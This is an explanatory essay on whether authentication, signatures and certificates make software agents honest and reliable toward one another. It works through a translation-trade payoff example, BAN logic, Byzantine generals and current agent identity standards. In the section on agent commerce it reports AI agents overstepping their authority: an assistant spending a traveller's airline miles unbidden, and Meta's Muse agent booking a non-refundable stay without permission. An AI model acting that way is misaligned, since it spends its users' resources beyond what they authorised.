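# Whether Authentication and Security Barriers Can Make Agents Honest and Reliable Toward Each Other

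## What do authentication, honesty and reliability mean between software agents?

A software agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person or organisation, called its operator, and has some freedom in how it does so. It may look for a supplier, bargain over a price, or pass part of a job to another program. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that interact. The system is open if agents built and owned by different parties can join and leave it. Operators in an open system may be strangers or competitors.

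Early agent systems were mostly closed. Poslad and Calisti, in *Towards improved trust and security in FIPA agent platforms*, describe them as proprietary environments in which largely benevolent agents worked together, and warn that agents on the internet cannot assume others are benevolent. *Trust in multi-agent systems*, a survey by Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), explains that agents in an open system represent different stakeholders with different aims, so the most plausible way to design an agent is to have it maximise its own side's gain. Interests can then clash without malice. For example, a buyer wants good work at a low price, while the seller would rather do little work for a high price.

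Agents also have little information about each other. Google published the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025 so that one agent can delegate work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque. The delegating agent cannot see the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan. It receives a published description, a task number, and the states the task passes through.

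### A trade between two agents

Suppose a buyer agent needs a document translated. A good translation is worth 130 to the buyer's operator, and the buyer pays 100 for it in advance. The supplier agent can do the job properly at a cost of 70, or return worthless text at a cost of 10.

| | Supplier's cost | Supplier's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 70 | 100 − 70 = 30 | 130 − 100 = 30 |
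| Worthless work | 10 | 100 − 10 = 90 | 0 − 100 = −100 |
| No trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Honest work creates a surplus of 60, which the two sides split evenly. Cheating wastes 10 overall, but it pays the supplier 60 more than honest work does, and the buyer has already paid. If the trade happens once and the supplier cares only about its own payoff, it cheats. A buyer that foresees this does not hire, and each side forgoes the 30 it would have gained from honest work.

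### Honesty and reliability

An agent is honest if it doesn't assert or imply to another agent anything it believes is false. An agent's beliefs, in this sense, are the information on which it bases its decisions. For example, a supplier is dishonest if its records put the cost of a job at 70 and it plans its bids on that figure, but it tells the buyer that the cost is 95. An agent is reliable if it consistently does what it has undertaken to do, to the agreed standard.

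If that same supplier delivers an excellent translation every time, it is reliable but dishonest. In a worse case from Ramchurn and colleagues, an agent acting as a company's accountant reports fictitious profits to raise the share price and still satisfies its role. Reliability can also fail without dishonesty. A supplier whose developers tested it badly may believe that it handles legal Finnish, advertise this in good faith, spend the full 70 on the job and return a text full of errors. It asserted nothing that it believed false. A supplier that correctly warns its customers every week that it will be late is also honest, but they shouldn't rely on it to meet a deadline.

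A supplier that deliberately cheats in the translation trade is usually both dishonest and unreliable. Accepting an order implies that the supplier intends to translate the document, so the acceptance is a lie if it already plans to send junk. If it accepts in good faith but drops the work for a better-paid job, it becomes dishonest when it delivers junk as a translation. The buyer loses 100 in both cases. It also loses 100 to an honest supplier whose best effort is worthless, although that supplier earns only 30. The buyer therefore cannot tell from the size of its loss which failure occurred.

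The designers of agent languages faced the problem of honesty early. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body established in 1996, formally defined its message language so that messages match what the sender believes, desires and intends. Poslad and Calisti point out that this match holds only if agents are truthful, and that FIPA cannot prevent an agent from being "economical with the truth".

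### What trust adds

Ramchurn and colleagues define trust as a belief that the other party will act as it has announced (being honest and reliable), or will reciprocate for the good of both, "given an opportunity to defect to get higher payoffs". To defect is to break the arrangement for one's own gain, which here means sending the worthless text. Under this definition, the buyer trusts the supplier when it expects honest work even though the supplier could gain the extra 60 by cheating. If cheating would cost the supplier money, the buyer can expect honest work based only on a belief about the supplier's incentives.

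Since this kind of trust is a belief, the buyer can express it as a probability *p* that the supplier will do honest work. The buyer's expected gain from hiring is then 130*p* − 100, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 100/130, or about 77%. A buyer that thinks three in four suppliers are honest should therefore not hire one.

The survey also distinguishes individual-level trust, where an agent holds beliefs about its partners, from system-level trust, where the rules of the interaction force participants to be trustworthy. System-level trust doesn't quite fit the definition, because rules that work perfectly leave no profitable defection to resist. The distinction is still useful because it separates two options for a buyer, estimating *p* more accurately and trading only where the rules have changed the supplier's payoffs.

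Ramchurn and colleagues note that network security uses "trust" in yet another sense, to mean that a user can prove they are who they claim to be. They concede that this does not fully fit their own definition, but they count it as a basic requirement for everything else, because an agent cannot keep a record of a partner it cannot recognise.

### How signatures and certificates work

Authentication checks that an agent has the identity it claims, or that a message comes from its stated sender. Authorization determines what an identified agent may do. A security barrier is any mechanism that blocks entry, access or tampering. Authentication and authorization are both security barriers, as are passwords and access lists. An admitted agent is one that has passed a system's entry checks.

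Authentication between strangers usually rests on digital signatures, which work as follows:

1. The supplier's operator generates two mathematically linked keys. The private key stays secret, and the public key goes to anyone who wants it.
2. To sign a message, the supplier computes a digest of it, a short string of fixed length that changes if even one character of the message changes. It then combines the digest with the private key. The result is the signature, and it travels with the message.
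3. The buyer computes the digest of the message it received and checks the signature against the public key. The check succeeds only if the message is unaltered and the signer had the matching private key.

A thief who copies the private key can also sign messages. The public key doesn't include a name either, so the buyer knows that the holder of that key sent the message but not who the holder is.

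A certificate is a signed statement that binds a public key to a name. To get one, the operator sends its public key to a certification authority with proof of its identity, such as company papers or control of a web domain. The authority checks the proof and signs the certificate. The buyer already holds the authority's public key and uses it to check the signature. Certificates are public and anyone can copy one, so the buyer also sends the supplier a fresh random number to sign, which only the holder of the private key can do. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes this step in a scheme for agent credentials. The holder signs its credential together with the verifier's new number, so an impostor cannot reuse a recording of an earlier exchange.

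All this assumes that the buyer has the authority's key and a reason to rely on it. According to Ramchurn and colleagues, the two most popular models in 2004 were X.509 and PGP (Pretty Good Privacy). X.509 is strictly hierarchical: a root authority certifies lesser authorities, and one of those certifies the supplier. The buyer needs only the root's key to check each signature down the chain. PGP has no hierarchy. Any key holder can sign another's key, which produces a web of trust. For example, the buyer's operator may know a publisher that has dealt with the supplier in person and signed its key. The buyer then decides for itself whether that one signature is enough.

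The hierarchy works well between strangers, who need only a root in common, but a careless or compromised authority near the top can mislead everyone who depends on it. A web of trust has no such single point of failure, but a buyer may find no path of signatures to a newcomer. Poslad and Calisti were wary of using the full system of authorities for agents because they thought its complexity introduced weaknesses of its own.

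AgentDID is a third approach, in which whoever sets up the agent generates its keys and registers an identifier on a blockchain. Any verifier can look up the matching public key there without going through a central provider. Xu and colleagues measured delays of seconds and fees below one US dollar on an Ethereum test network. An issuer must still sign any further claim about the agent, and in their security analysis they assume that issuers do so correctly.

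### Four security requirements

Poslad, Charlton and Calisti (2003), in *Specifying Standard Security Mechanisms in Multi-agent Systems*, reviewed FIPA's work on security and the problems that developers face at each level of an agent system. Ramchurn and colleagues take from Poslad's group a list of four abilities that agents need if they are to trust each other and each other's messages:

- **Identity**: determining who an entity is, possibly including who owns an agent.
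- **Access permissions**: determining what rights an agent should have in the system, given its identity.
- **Content integrity**: determining whether software, a message or other data has changed since it left its source.
- **Content privacy**: ensuring that only the designated identities can examine a message or other data.

Keys and certificates can serve all four. Signatures let the recipient check integrity, certificates establish identity, permissions can follow from that identity, and encrypting a message with the recipient's public key keeps it private. None of the four concerns the quality of a translation, and Ramchurn and colleagues hold that such measures are not enough to make agents honest or reliable.

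### The same requirements in 2026

Agent systems now meet these requirements with a patchwork of standards. The first complication is that "the agent" can refer to several things. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four kinds of identity. For the supplier, these are the trained model it runs on; the agent proper, which is that model with a particular set of instructions, tools and credentials; the workload, which is the single running process that answers the buyer today; and the delegated identity, which is what a person or organisation has authorised it to do. Thousands of workloads can run from one configuration at once. SPIFFE, the mature standard for workloads, issues short-lived certificates after checking properties of the running process. This check is a form of attestation, or evidence of which software is running.

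An A2A agent describes itself in an Agent Card, a file published at a fixed address on its web domain. The card lists the agent's name, its abilities, the addresses where it takes requests, and how a client must authenticate. The supplier reports these abilities itself, and the reference documentation in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* calls skills "largely a descriptive concept". Ghumare reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol, whose version 1.0 dates from March 2026.

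A card can include a signature. The signer first puts the card into a canonical form, because two files with the same content can differ in spacing or field order and so yield different digests. It then signs that form and adds a pointer to the public key. The client fetches the key, rebuilds the canonical form and checks the signature. This protects the client against someone who alters a genuine card to divert the work and the advance payment to a different address. Ghumare stresses that signing protects the card's integrity but does not establish the signer's identity, since an impostor can publish its own card and sign it with its own key. The client has to decide separately whether it wants to delegate to the organisation behind the key.

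Access tokens carry permissions between agents. Model Context Protocol (2026), the July revision of a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, builds on the widely used OAuth framework and defines three roles. An authorization server issues the token, consulting the user if necessary. A client presents the token on the resource owner's behalf. The server that protects the resource accepts the token and responds. In the translation trade, the buyer's operator could arrange for a token that lets the supplier read one document from its files and nothing else. A draft of the Model Context Protocol makes authorization optional, so not every server requires a token.

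Tokens also weaken the link between identity and permissions in the list of four, where permissions were derived from identity. Flanagan (2026) observes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software sends a request reveals little about whether to allow it. An agent can also prove its authority without revealing which person granted it.

Privacy still relies on encryption in transit, but a newer idea is to limit what an agent reveals to its partner. *Agent-SD-JWT*, an Internet-Draft from February 2026 that is not yet a standard, proposes agent cards with selective disclosure. An issuer signs hashes of the card's separate entries, the agent shows each partner only the entries that partner needs, and the partner checks them against the signed hashes.

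Delegated credentials are the least settled part. Suppose an operator authorises its buyer agent to spend 100 on a translation, and the buyer asks a sub-agent to find quotes. The sub-agent's credential should trace back to the operator and permit less than the buyer's own, perhaps allowing it to request quotes but not pay. Otsuka and colleagues state the rule that each delegation must narrow the scope, so that no later agent gains powers the operator never granted. They find that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but that no deployed standard lets a supplier verify a chain of several.

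A2A partly handles cases where an agent finds mid-task that it lacks authority. The agent can put the task into a waiting state and pass a request for a credential or human approval back up the chain. Ghumare adds, citing the specification, that credentials should travel outside the chain, where the agents in between cannot read them, and that entering the waiting state does not itself grant permission.

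Many organisations fall short of even these standards. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If five agents share one key, a supplier cannot tell which of them placed an order.

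## What does a passed identity check prove, and what does it leave open?

Suppose an open system gave every agent its own key and had a careful authority behind every certificate. Its members could still cheat each other, according to an argument that Ramchurn and colleagues make near the end of their survey. In steps, it runs:

1. Authenticating measures keep out agents that the system does not allow in, and identify the agents that it does.
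2. An agent that the system has admitted and identified may still gain by lying or by breaking its undertakings.
3. Neither exclusion nor identification removes that gain or prevents the agent from pursuing it.
4. So authenticating measures do not suffice to make agents act honestly and reliably towards each other.

The survey states the first step and the conclusion together. The second step comes from its introduction, which describes agents in open systems as pursuing gain for their own side. The survey doesn't state the third step, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

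### How well the steps hold up

An ordinary certificate binds a key to a name, so it helps only with identification and exclusion. But the survey describes a scheme in which an issuer may certify anything about an agent, including how reliable the issuer thinks the agent is, and suggests certifying agents that meet standards of good conduct.

Permissions can also guarantee more than the argument implies. If a supplier promises to read only one document, and its access token opens only that document, it will keep its promise whatever its intentions. A barrier can enforce a promise not to do something the system can block, but it cannot ensure that the supplier keeps a promise to translate well.

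Agents that have been admitted to a system can still gain by cheating. A certified supplier in the translation trade earns 90 from junk and 30 from honest work. Ramchurn and colleagues describe a seller that supplies poor goods, leaves the system as soon as it has the money, and rejoins under a new identity. *Developing Secure Agent Systems Using Delegation Based Trust Management*, by Kagal, Finin and Joshi, describes a problem on FIPA platforms, where agents advertise their services in a shared directory. FIPA did not specify how this registration should work, so a malicious agent could list services that do not exist or misdescribe real ones.

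The argument depends most on an unstated assumption that identification leaves the gain from cheating in place. This is true of authentication on its own, but it can fail once someone attaches a penalty to the identity. Let *q* be the chance that a cheating supplier is penalised, and *L* the size of the penalty. Cheating earns 90 − *qL* on average, against 30 for honest work, so cheating is more profitable as long as *qL* is below 60. Identification can raise *q*, because nobody can fine or avoid a supplier they cannot recognise, but it doesn't create a penalty. If no court, marketplace or customer will act on the supplier's name, *L* is zero and the supplier still earns 90 by cheating.

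This is enough to support the conclusion that authentication does not by itself guarantee good conduct. It could still improve conduct a good deal. Ramchurn and colleagues seem to mean something stronger when they write that these measures "only represent a barrier" or only permit identification, but their argument does not show that agents behave the same whether or not others can identify them.

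### A valid certificate on a worthless translation

The result of the buyer's check depends on the authority's key, the contents of the certificate and the supplier's private key, not on whether the supplier will spend 70 on the job or 10. The supplier may not have decided that yet, and one that is about to send junk passes just as an honest one does.

The check therefore doesn't change the buyer's estimate of *p*, the probability of honest work. Suppose the buyer thinks 75% of suppliers are honest and any supplier can get a certificate by showing its company papers. After a successful check, *p* is still 75%, and the expected gain from hiring is 130 × 0.75 − 100 = −2.5. The certificate would raise *p* only if honest suppliers were more likely than cheats to have one.

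### From "Q said X" to X

In the late 1980s Burrows, Abadi and Needham, in *A Logic of Authentication*, gave formal rules for working out what each party to an authentication protocol is entitled to believe after each message. The rules show exactly how much a passed check proves. The logic, known as BAN after their initials, exposed serious errors in published protocols, but Abadi and Tuttle write in *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication* that it also caused some confusion, which they tried to clear up by defining its meaning more carefully.

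Let P and Q be two parties and X a statement. For signed messages, the reasoning has three stages:

1. P receives X signed with a key that P believes is Q's. P may conclude that Q once said X.
2. P also believes that X is fresh, meaning that nobody sent it before the current exchange. P may conclude that Q believes X now. Without freshness, an attacker might be replaying an old message.
3. P also believes that Q has jurisdiction over X. P may conclude X.

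The last stage is the jurisdiction rule. In words, if P believes that Q has jurisdiction over X, and P believes that Q believes X, then P believes X. In symbols:

P |≡ (Q |⇒ X), P |≡ (Q |≡ X) ⊢ P |≡ X

Here |≡ means "believes", |⇒ means "has jurisdiction over", and ⊢ means "therefore". Having jurisdiction over a statement means being an authority on it. *A semantics for BAN logic* defines this to mean that if Q believes X, Q is right.

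A signature supports "Q said X", and a fresh number supports "Q believes X". Neither supports the assumption that Q is an authority on X. P must already assume that, or P can conclude only that Q believes X, not that X is true. Burrows and colleagues used the logic to compare protocols by the assumptions they require and the beliefs they produce. Jøsang's 2007 lecture notes, *Trust and Reputation Systems*, describe security protocols in general as carrying trust from the assumptions, where it already exists, to the conclusions, where someone needs it.

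Certificates rely on this rule. The buyer believes that a key belongs to the supplier because the certification authority says so and the buyer treats the authority as having jurisdiction over which key belongs to whom. That jurisdiction covers only keys and names, so it does not make the certification authority an expert on translation or the supplier an authority on anything.

Three statements by the supplier show what the buyer would have to add:

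- **"This job costs me 95."** The supplier knows its own costs, so the buyer could reasonably treat it as an authority on them. But its records put the cost at 70. The statement is false because the supplier doesn't believe what it says.
- **"I can translate legal Finnish."** The supplier believes this, but its developers tested it badly. The statement is false because the supplier is not an authority on its own ability.
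- **"I will deliver a good translation."** The buyer needs the supplier to mean this, and it also needs the supplier's intention to lead to a good translation.

The false cost exposes a second assumption in BAN logic, that parties believe what they say when they say it. The logic relies on this to move from "Q said X" to "Q believes X". *A semantics for BAN logic* defines freshness so that anyone who said a fresh message together with some statement believes that statement. The assumption suited the logic's purpose, which was to protect parties that trusted each other from outsiders who eavesdrop, replay messages or forge them. In an open agent system, making this assumption means taking for granted the honesty that the buyer is trying to establish.

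For a promise, then, the two assumptions correspond closely to honesty and reliability, the two properties in the conclusion of Ramchurn and colleagues. The supplier must be honest for us to infer what it believes from what it said, and reliable for us to infer that it will deliver from its belief that it will. The authentication check doesn't supply either property.

### Who the agent is, what kind it is, and what it will do

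The buyer has three separate things to find out before it hires.

| Unknown | In the translation trade | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Who the agent is | Which company runs the supplier | A certificate and a signed fresh number |
| What kind of agent it is | Which software it runs, and whether it can translate legal Finnish | Attestation, tests, credentials from others |
| What it will do | Whether it will spend 70 or 10 on this job | Its incentives, past conduct and abilities |

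Authentication deals only with who the agent is. A buyer who knows which company runs the supplier's agent still doesn't know what kind of agent it is, because the company can replace the model overnight and keep the same certificate. Even if the buyer knows the software, the agent's behavior remains uncertain, since the same program may work carefully for a regular customer and cut corners for a stranger.

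The buyer's decision depends only on what the supplier will do. The supplier's name and software don't appear in the buyer's expected gain, 130*p* − 100, so they matter only as evidence about *p*. How good that evidence is depends on what else the buyer knows. *Weaving a Web of Trust* gives the example of a parent deciding whether a web page is suitable for a child. The parent might go by who wrote the page, a rating from an agency they trust, or whether the page is on a blacklist. Cryptography can prove who issued the rating, but the parent still relies on the agency's judgment.

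Kagal and colleagues at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, write that agents in an open environment must do business even when knowing each other's true identities is "un-informative". For example, a buyer that has never heard of a company learns very little from proof that it is dealing with that company. The group proposes that agents instead decide based on each other's properties, such as membership of an organisation or recommendations from other agents. The other agent proves these properties with credentials, and a written policy specifies which credentials each request requires.

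This lets a newcomer obtain service without being known, but the jurisdiction rule still applies. A credential is an issuer's statement, so whoever relies on it must assume that the issuer is honest and knows the subject. Membership of a translators' association may also be poor evidence of how the next job will go. The proposal works best for access control, where the decision is whether to grant a request, because the policy can simply define which properties are enough.

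Kagal and colleagues also use identities in their design. Agents sign every request so that the platform can hold them accountable. The platform also gives each registered agent a short-lived certificate, whose duration depends on the agent's reputation on that platform. A name that is uninformative at first can become informative once the platform has a record for that agent.

### Trust in an identity and trust in a service

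Jøsang's *Trust and Reputation Systems* (2009) distinguishes two beliefs that people can easily confuse when they see a certificate. Identity trust is the belief that an entity's identity is as claimed. Service provision trust, or provision trust, is trust in a service and the party that provides it. A buyer that has checked the supplier's certificate has good grounds for identity trust, but it needs provision trust to justify paying 100 in advance.

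Jøsang also lists context trust, the belief that the necessary systems and institutions are in place to support a risky transaction. In the translation trade, these include any court or marketplace that could impose the penalty *L*. If the buyer is confident of such a penalty, it may hire a supplier it knows little about beyond a name.

Adding more certificates does not turn identity trust into provision trust. According to the lecture notes, trust always has a scope, such as "being authentic" or "providing reliable information", and it passes along a chain only if every earlier link covers the scope of the last one. In Jøsang's example, Alice relies on Bob for childcare, and Bob relies on Eric for car repairs. This gives Alice no reason to trust Eric with her child or her car. Each link in a certificate chain concerns which key belongs to which name, so a more careful root authority would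 give the buyer more confidence in the supplier's name but not in the translation.

The notes describe how online banks used to tell customers to look for a padlock in the browser as a sign that a transaction was secure. Browsers also showed the padlock on phishing sites, which imitate a bank to steal passwords, so a customer could have an encrypted connection to a thief. Jøsang concludes that SSL, the protocol behind the padlock, provided no practical authentication. The padlock was poor support even for identity trust, yet it encouraged people to start banking online.

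### Hard and soft security

The distinction between barriers and social pressure goes back at least to 1996. Jøsang credits it to Rasmusson and Janson, who called traditional mechanisms such as authentication and access control "hard security" and social control by the participants themselves "soft security". They also tried out social control in a simulated market.

Hard security protects an owner's resources from anyone who breaks the owner's policy on who may do what. Its standard aims are to keep the owner's information private, unaltered and accessible (confidentiality, integrity and availability). Jøsang argues that online trade often reverses the problem, because users need protection from the people who offer the resources. A junk translation violates none of the three aims, because the supplier had permission to read the document, nobody tampered with the text on its way back, and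 the service stayed up. Jøsang's 2009 tutorial lists low-quality services, misrepresented services, incorrect information and fraud as dangers that information security does not cover.

Soft security is meant to address these dangers, but the rules it enforces are vaguer. A misleading description of a service may be legal where the provider is based, even if the customer feels cheated. Jøsang therefore defines soft security by a community's shared ethical norms, which its members follow and jointly enforce. He expects these norms to emerge from the conduct of a few key players and the average user, without anyone writing them down precisely. His main example is a reputation system, where members rate each other and poor ratings drive customers away.

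Some remedies fit neither label well. A marketplace that holds the buyer's payment until the translation passes a test uses a fixed rule instead of social pressure, but the rule works by changing what the supplier earns. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has questioned whether securing conduct in such ways produces trust. For a buyer that only wants a usable translation, it matters more whether the supplier can still profit from a bad one.

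### Why penalties need stable identities

Ramchurn and colleagues call authentication a "first line of defence" against malicious agents, and the translation trade shows what a buyer could lose without it. Suppose the buyer knows a company that does honest work 90% of the time. Hiring it is worth 130 × 0.9 − 100 = 17 on average. Now suppose one in five offers in the company's name comes from an impostor who will deliver nothing of value. If the buyer cannot tell the impostors' offers from the company's, *p* falls to 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and hiring loses 6.4 on average. An identity check that catches the impostors restores the gain of 17, but it does not change how the company behaves.

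Authentication also lets customers punish a cheating supplier by refusing to deal with it again. The supplier earns 30 from each honest trade and an extra 60 from cheating once. If it values future trades as much as present ones, it ends up worse off when cheating loses it more than two future trades. Customers can refuse those trades only if they recognise the supplier when it returns.

An ordinary identity check can show that the agent asking for work today holds the same key as the agent that cheated last week, but it can't show that the holder of a different key is a different party. A supplier with two certificates in different names can cheat under one and keep trading under the other. A seller can also escape its record by leaving and rejoining under a new name. Penalties therefore need an issuer that ties each agent to a lasting operator, or at least makes new names expensive.

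### When one owner built every agent

The argument of Ramchurn and colleagues is much weaker in a closed system. Suppose one company owns both the buyer and the supplier. The payment of 100 cancels out because it moves between the company's own accounts. Honest work leaves the company with 130 − 70 = 60, while junk costs it 10 and produces nothing. A company that builds both agents has no reason to build a supplier that cheats, which removes the main support for the premise that an admitted agent can gain by cheating. The company still has to stop outsiders from posing as its agents, and authentication is the right tool for that.

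Kagal and colleagues write that in a closed environment the problem "reduces to authentication". They mean closed in a slightly different sense, where agents deal with familiar partners whose rights and credibility they already know, though the partners may have different owners. In BAN terms, the buyer already has reasons to rely on what the supplier says and only needs proof that the supplier is the one speaking.

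Even under common ownership, the trade can fail. The supplier may be bad at legal Finnish. An intruder who takes control of the supplier can use its private key to pass every identity check. The company can also accidentally recreate the conflict by rewarding the supplier agent for its own margin (the payment it receives minus its costs). The agent then again scores 90 for junk and 30 for honest work, even though the company loses money whenever the agent chooses junk.

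## Do agents behave better once they can be identified?

Defenders of identity checks can argue that a certificate improves conduct even if it reveals nothing about the next translation. A supplier that has signed a promise cannot plausibly deny having made it, a property security engineers call non-repudiation. A cheated customer can therefore prove its case to a court or a marketplace, and a supplier that expects this has a reason to behave well.

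Suppose the supplier in the translation trade signs both the order, which specifies a complete translation, and the text it delivers. If the text is junk, the buyer can take both documents to an arbiter. Because the supplier signed both, it can't claim that it promised only a rough draft or that the buyer swapped a good translation for a bad one. Without signatures, the arbiter would have only the two parties' conflicting accounts.

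Signed records therefore raise *q*, the chance that a cheating supplier pays a penalty. Suppose a marketplace charges suppliers 80 for proven cheating. If one cheated buyer in ten can prove its case, cheating earns 90 − 0.1 × 80 = 82 on average, compared with 30 from honest work. If signatures let eight in ten prove it, the same penalty reduces the average gain from cheating to 90 − 0.8 × 80 = 26, which is less than honest work earns.

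This assumes that the marketplace can recognise a bad translation and collect the 80 from whoever runs the supplier. Much of the current interest in agent identity comes from the difficulty of collecting, since a claimant can do little with a key that can't be traced to anyone.

### Identity as the missing layer of agent commerce

Indicio, a company that offers digital credentials, argues that agent commerce lacks an identity layer and that another payment protocol will not supply one. Biometric Update's *Indicio* reports the company's example of a traveller who lets her household's AI assistant log in to her frequent flyer account to monitor fares. The assistant then spends 120,000 miles without her authorisation. The request may have come from her husband or from an intruder, but the airline can tell only that someone used the miles. Trevor Butterworth of Indicio compares the login to a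 hotel room key, which opens the door for anyone who holds it.

Under Indicio's proposal, a government, bank or airline issues a user a credential, which the user then uses to authorise an agent. Whenever the agent acts, it presents proof of that authorisation, signed with its own key. An airline receiving a request can then check who issued the credential, whether anyone has altered it, and whom the agent is acting for. The user can withdraw the agent's authority at any time. Butterworth argues that Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, two protocols for purchases by agents, handle authorisation but do not independently establish whom the agent represents.

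According to Biometric Update, United Airlines said it would block unauthorised third-party agents after it saw unintended purchases and account changes. Delta, by contrast, lets agents book through a customer's authenticated account and holds the customer responsible for overseeing them. Delta's policy is close to a pure version of the accountability argument, because the airline doesn't need to know whether an agent is trustworthy if it knows who is responsible for the agent's mistakes.

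Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, the standards group behind passkeys, asks for the same thing in general terms. Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector* quotes him as requiring that "every action traces directly back to a real person who can withdraw authority". The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) proposes a chain of signatures leading from the agent to a verified individual within a verified organisation. It says identity alone is not enough, and also wants machine-readable limits on what an agent may do, enforcement of those limits while the agent runs, and auditable records.

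These advocates claim that someone will answer for an identified agent's actions, but they don't generally claim that identification makes the agent honest. Some of Indicio's own material shows why this difference matters. Meta employees who tested Meta's Muse agent complained that it booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission, though Meta called such cases isolated incidents. A perfect credential would only have traced the booking to the right customer. Indicio's remedy here is separate proof that the customer consented to the particular action, which the business can check before it accepts the booking.

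### Three generals and one traitor

Computer science has an exact result on what signatures achieve when some participants lie. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), imagine generals camped around an enemy city who communicate only by messenger. A commander orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat, and any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. The loyal generals need a procedure that guarantees two things:

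- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

A commander and two lieutenants exchange messages, and one of the three is a traitor. The messages are unsigned, so the traitor can lie about what someone else told him. Lieutenant 1 is loyal in both of the following cases.

| Traitor | Commander's order to Lieutenant 1 | Commander's order to Lieutenant 2 | Lieutenant 2's report to Lieutenant 1 |
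|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | Attack | Attack | "He said retreat" |
| The commander | Attack | Retreat | "He said retreat" |

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages whether the traitor is Lieutenant 2 or the commander. When Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, Lieutenant 1 must attack, because the loyal commander ordered an attack. He can't tell the two cases apart, so he must also attack when the commander is the traitor. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander orders him to, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

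Lamport, Shostak and Pease warn readers to distrust informal arguments of this kind, and refer them to the rigorous proof in their 1980 paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. According to a note on that paper, people had generally assumed until then that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them.

With unsigned messages, no procedure can handle *m* traitors among fewer than 3*m* + 1 generals. If a procedure could handle *m* traitors among 3*m* generals, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of *m* of them. One traitor among the three would control only *m* parts, which the procedure can handle, so three generals could cope with one traitor, which contradicts the first result.

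With one commander and three lieutenants, the loyal generals can agree on an order even if one of the four is a traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander ordered, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true versions and one false one, so he follows the true order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they share the same three versions and reach the same majority.

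When the generals sign their messages, nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter his signed order without detection, and anyone can verify the signature. If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, he can't forge a "retreat" order from a commander who signed only "attack", so Lieutenant 1 sees one valid order and obeys it. If the commander is the traitor and signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants show each other their orders. They can then act alike by following a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating when orders conflict. They also know that the commander is a traitor, because only he could have signed both orders.

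Signatures remove the need for more than three generals per traitor. The procedure works for any number of traitors, although there is nothing to solve unless at least two generals are loyal.

### What the signatures add

Lamport and colleagues assume that the receiver knows who sent each message, even when it is unsigned, so this result doesn't show that identification is better than anonymity. Lieutenant 2 knows that the commander told him to retreat, but he can't prove it to Lieutenant 1. A signature gives him evidence that he can pass on.

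In the translation trade, too, a buyer using a private connection may be sure it is talking to the right supplier but have nothing to show a marketplace later. For accountability, the signed order is more useful than the identity check at the start of the conversation. Two customers who compare signed promises can also discover that a supplier has sold both of them the same exclusive slot.

Signatures do not make the traitor loyal. The problem defines loyal generals as those who follow the procedure, while the traitor may do anything. It gives him no payoffs, so signatures cannot deter him by reducing them. If he is the commander and sends everyone the same disastrous signed order, all the loyal lieutenants obey it. Lamport and colleagues note that, similarly, a faulty input device may supply meaningless values to a computer system, and their solution guarantees only that every working processor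 uses the same ones.

A supplier can avoid contradicting itself just as easily. If it tells every customer that a job costs it 95 when its records put the cost at 70, its signed messages are consistent but false. Catching the lie requires comparing the messages with the records, just as catching a junk translation requires someone who can read both languages. The theorem shows that signatures supply evidence, but not whether the prospect of such evidence deters anyone.

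### South Korea's real-name rule

The best-known attempt to improve conduct by identifying people was in South Korea. A 2005 rule required identity checks for election-related discussion. In July 2007 the government extended it to all websites with more than 300,000 daily viewers, which covered 37 sites. Users had to verify themselves with a national identification number, although most sites still let them post under a nickname. Users could also face up to three years in prison or a fine of 20 million won, about $20,000, for online libel.

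*Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho and Kim, 2012) compared political forums on two sites covered by the rule. One was a large portal where people used nicknames. The other belonged to a newspaper and already displayed real names, so the rule should have made little difference there. Cho and Kim counted posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the rule took effect. To allow for seasonal changes, they did the same around the end of July 2006.

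| Posts with swear words, before → after | 2007, when the rule took effect | 2006, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Portal with nicknames | 5.16% → 3.71% | 5.95% → 6.68% |
| Newspaper site with real names | 4.66% → 4.71% | 6.88% → 5.17% |

Ordinary variation from one summer to the next may be almost as large as the rule's apparent effect on the portal. Swearing there fell by 1.45 percentage points in 2007 and rose by 0.73 points in 2006, a difference of 2.18 points in the rule's favor. The same subtraction for the newspaper site suggests that the rule increased swearing by 1.76 points, even though users there already posted under their real names.

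The results for individuals are weaker still. Of 199 portal users who had sworn in the month before the rule, 31.7% swore again in the month after it, compared with 30.2% of 378 such users in 2006. Cho and Kim also estimated that people who had posted once became less likely to swear again, while the most active posters became more likely to. Some of the overall improvement may reflect a change in who was posting.

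The study has a deeper problem as a test of identification. Cho and Kim mention in a footnote that most large Korean sites already verified their users at sign-up, and that existing subscribers had nothing further to do. Site operators could therefore link those subscribers' nicknames to their names both before and after July 2007. The rule may have made these users more aware of the link, or more afraid of prosecution. The study measures the effect of the law's arrival, including its publicity and threatened penalties.

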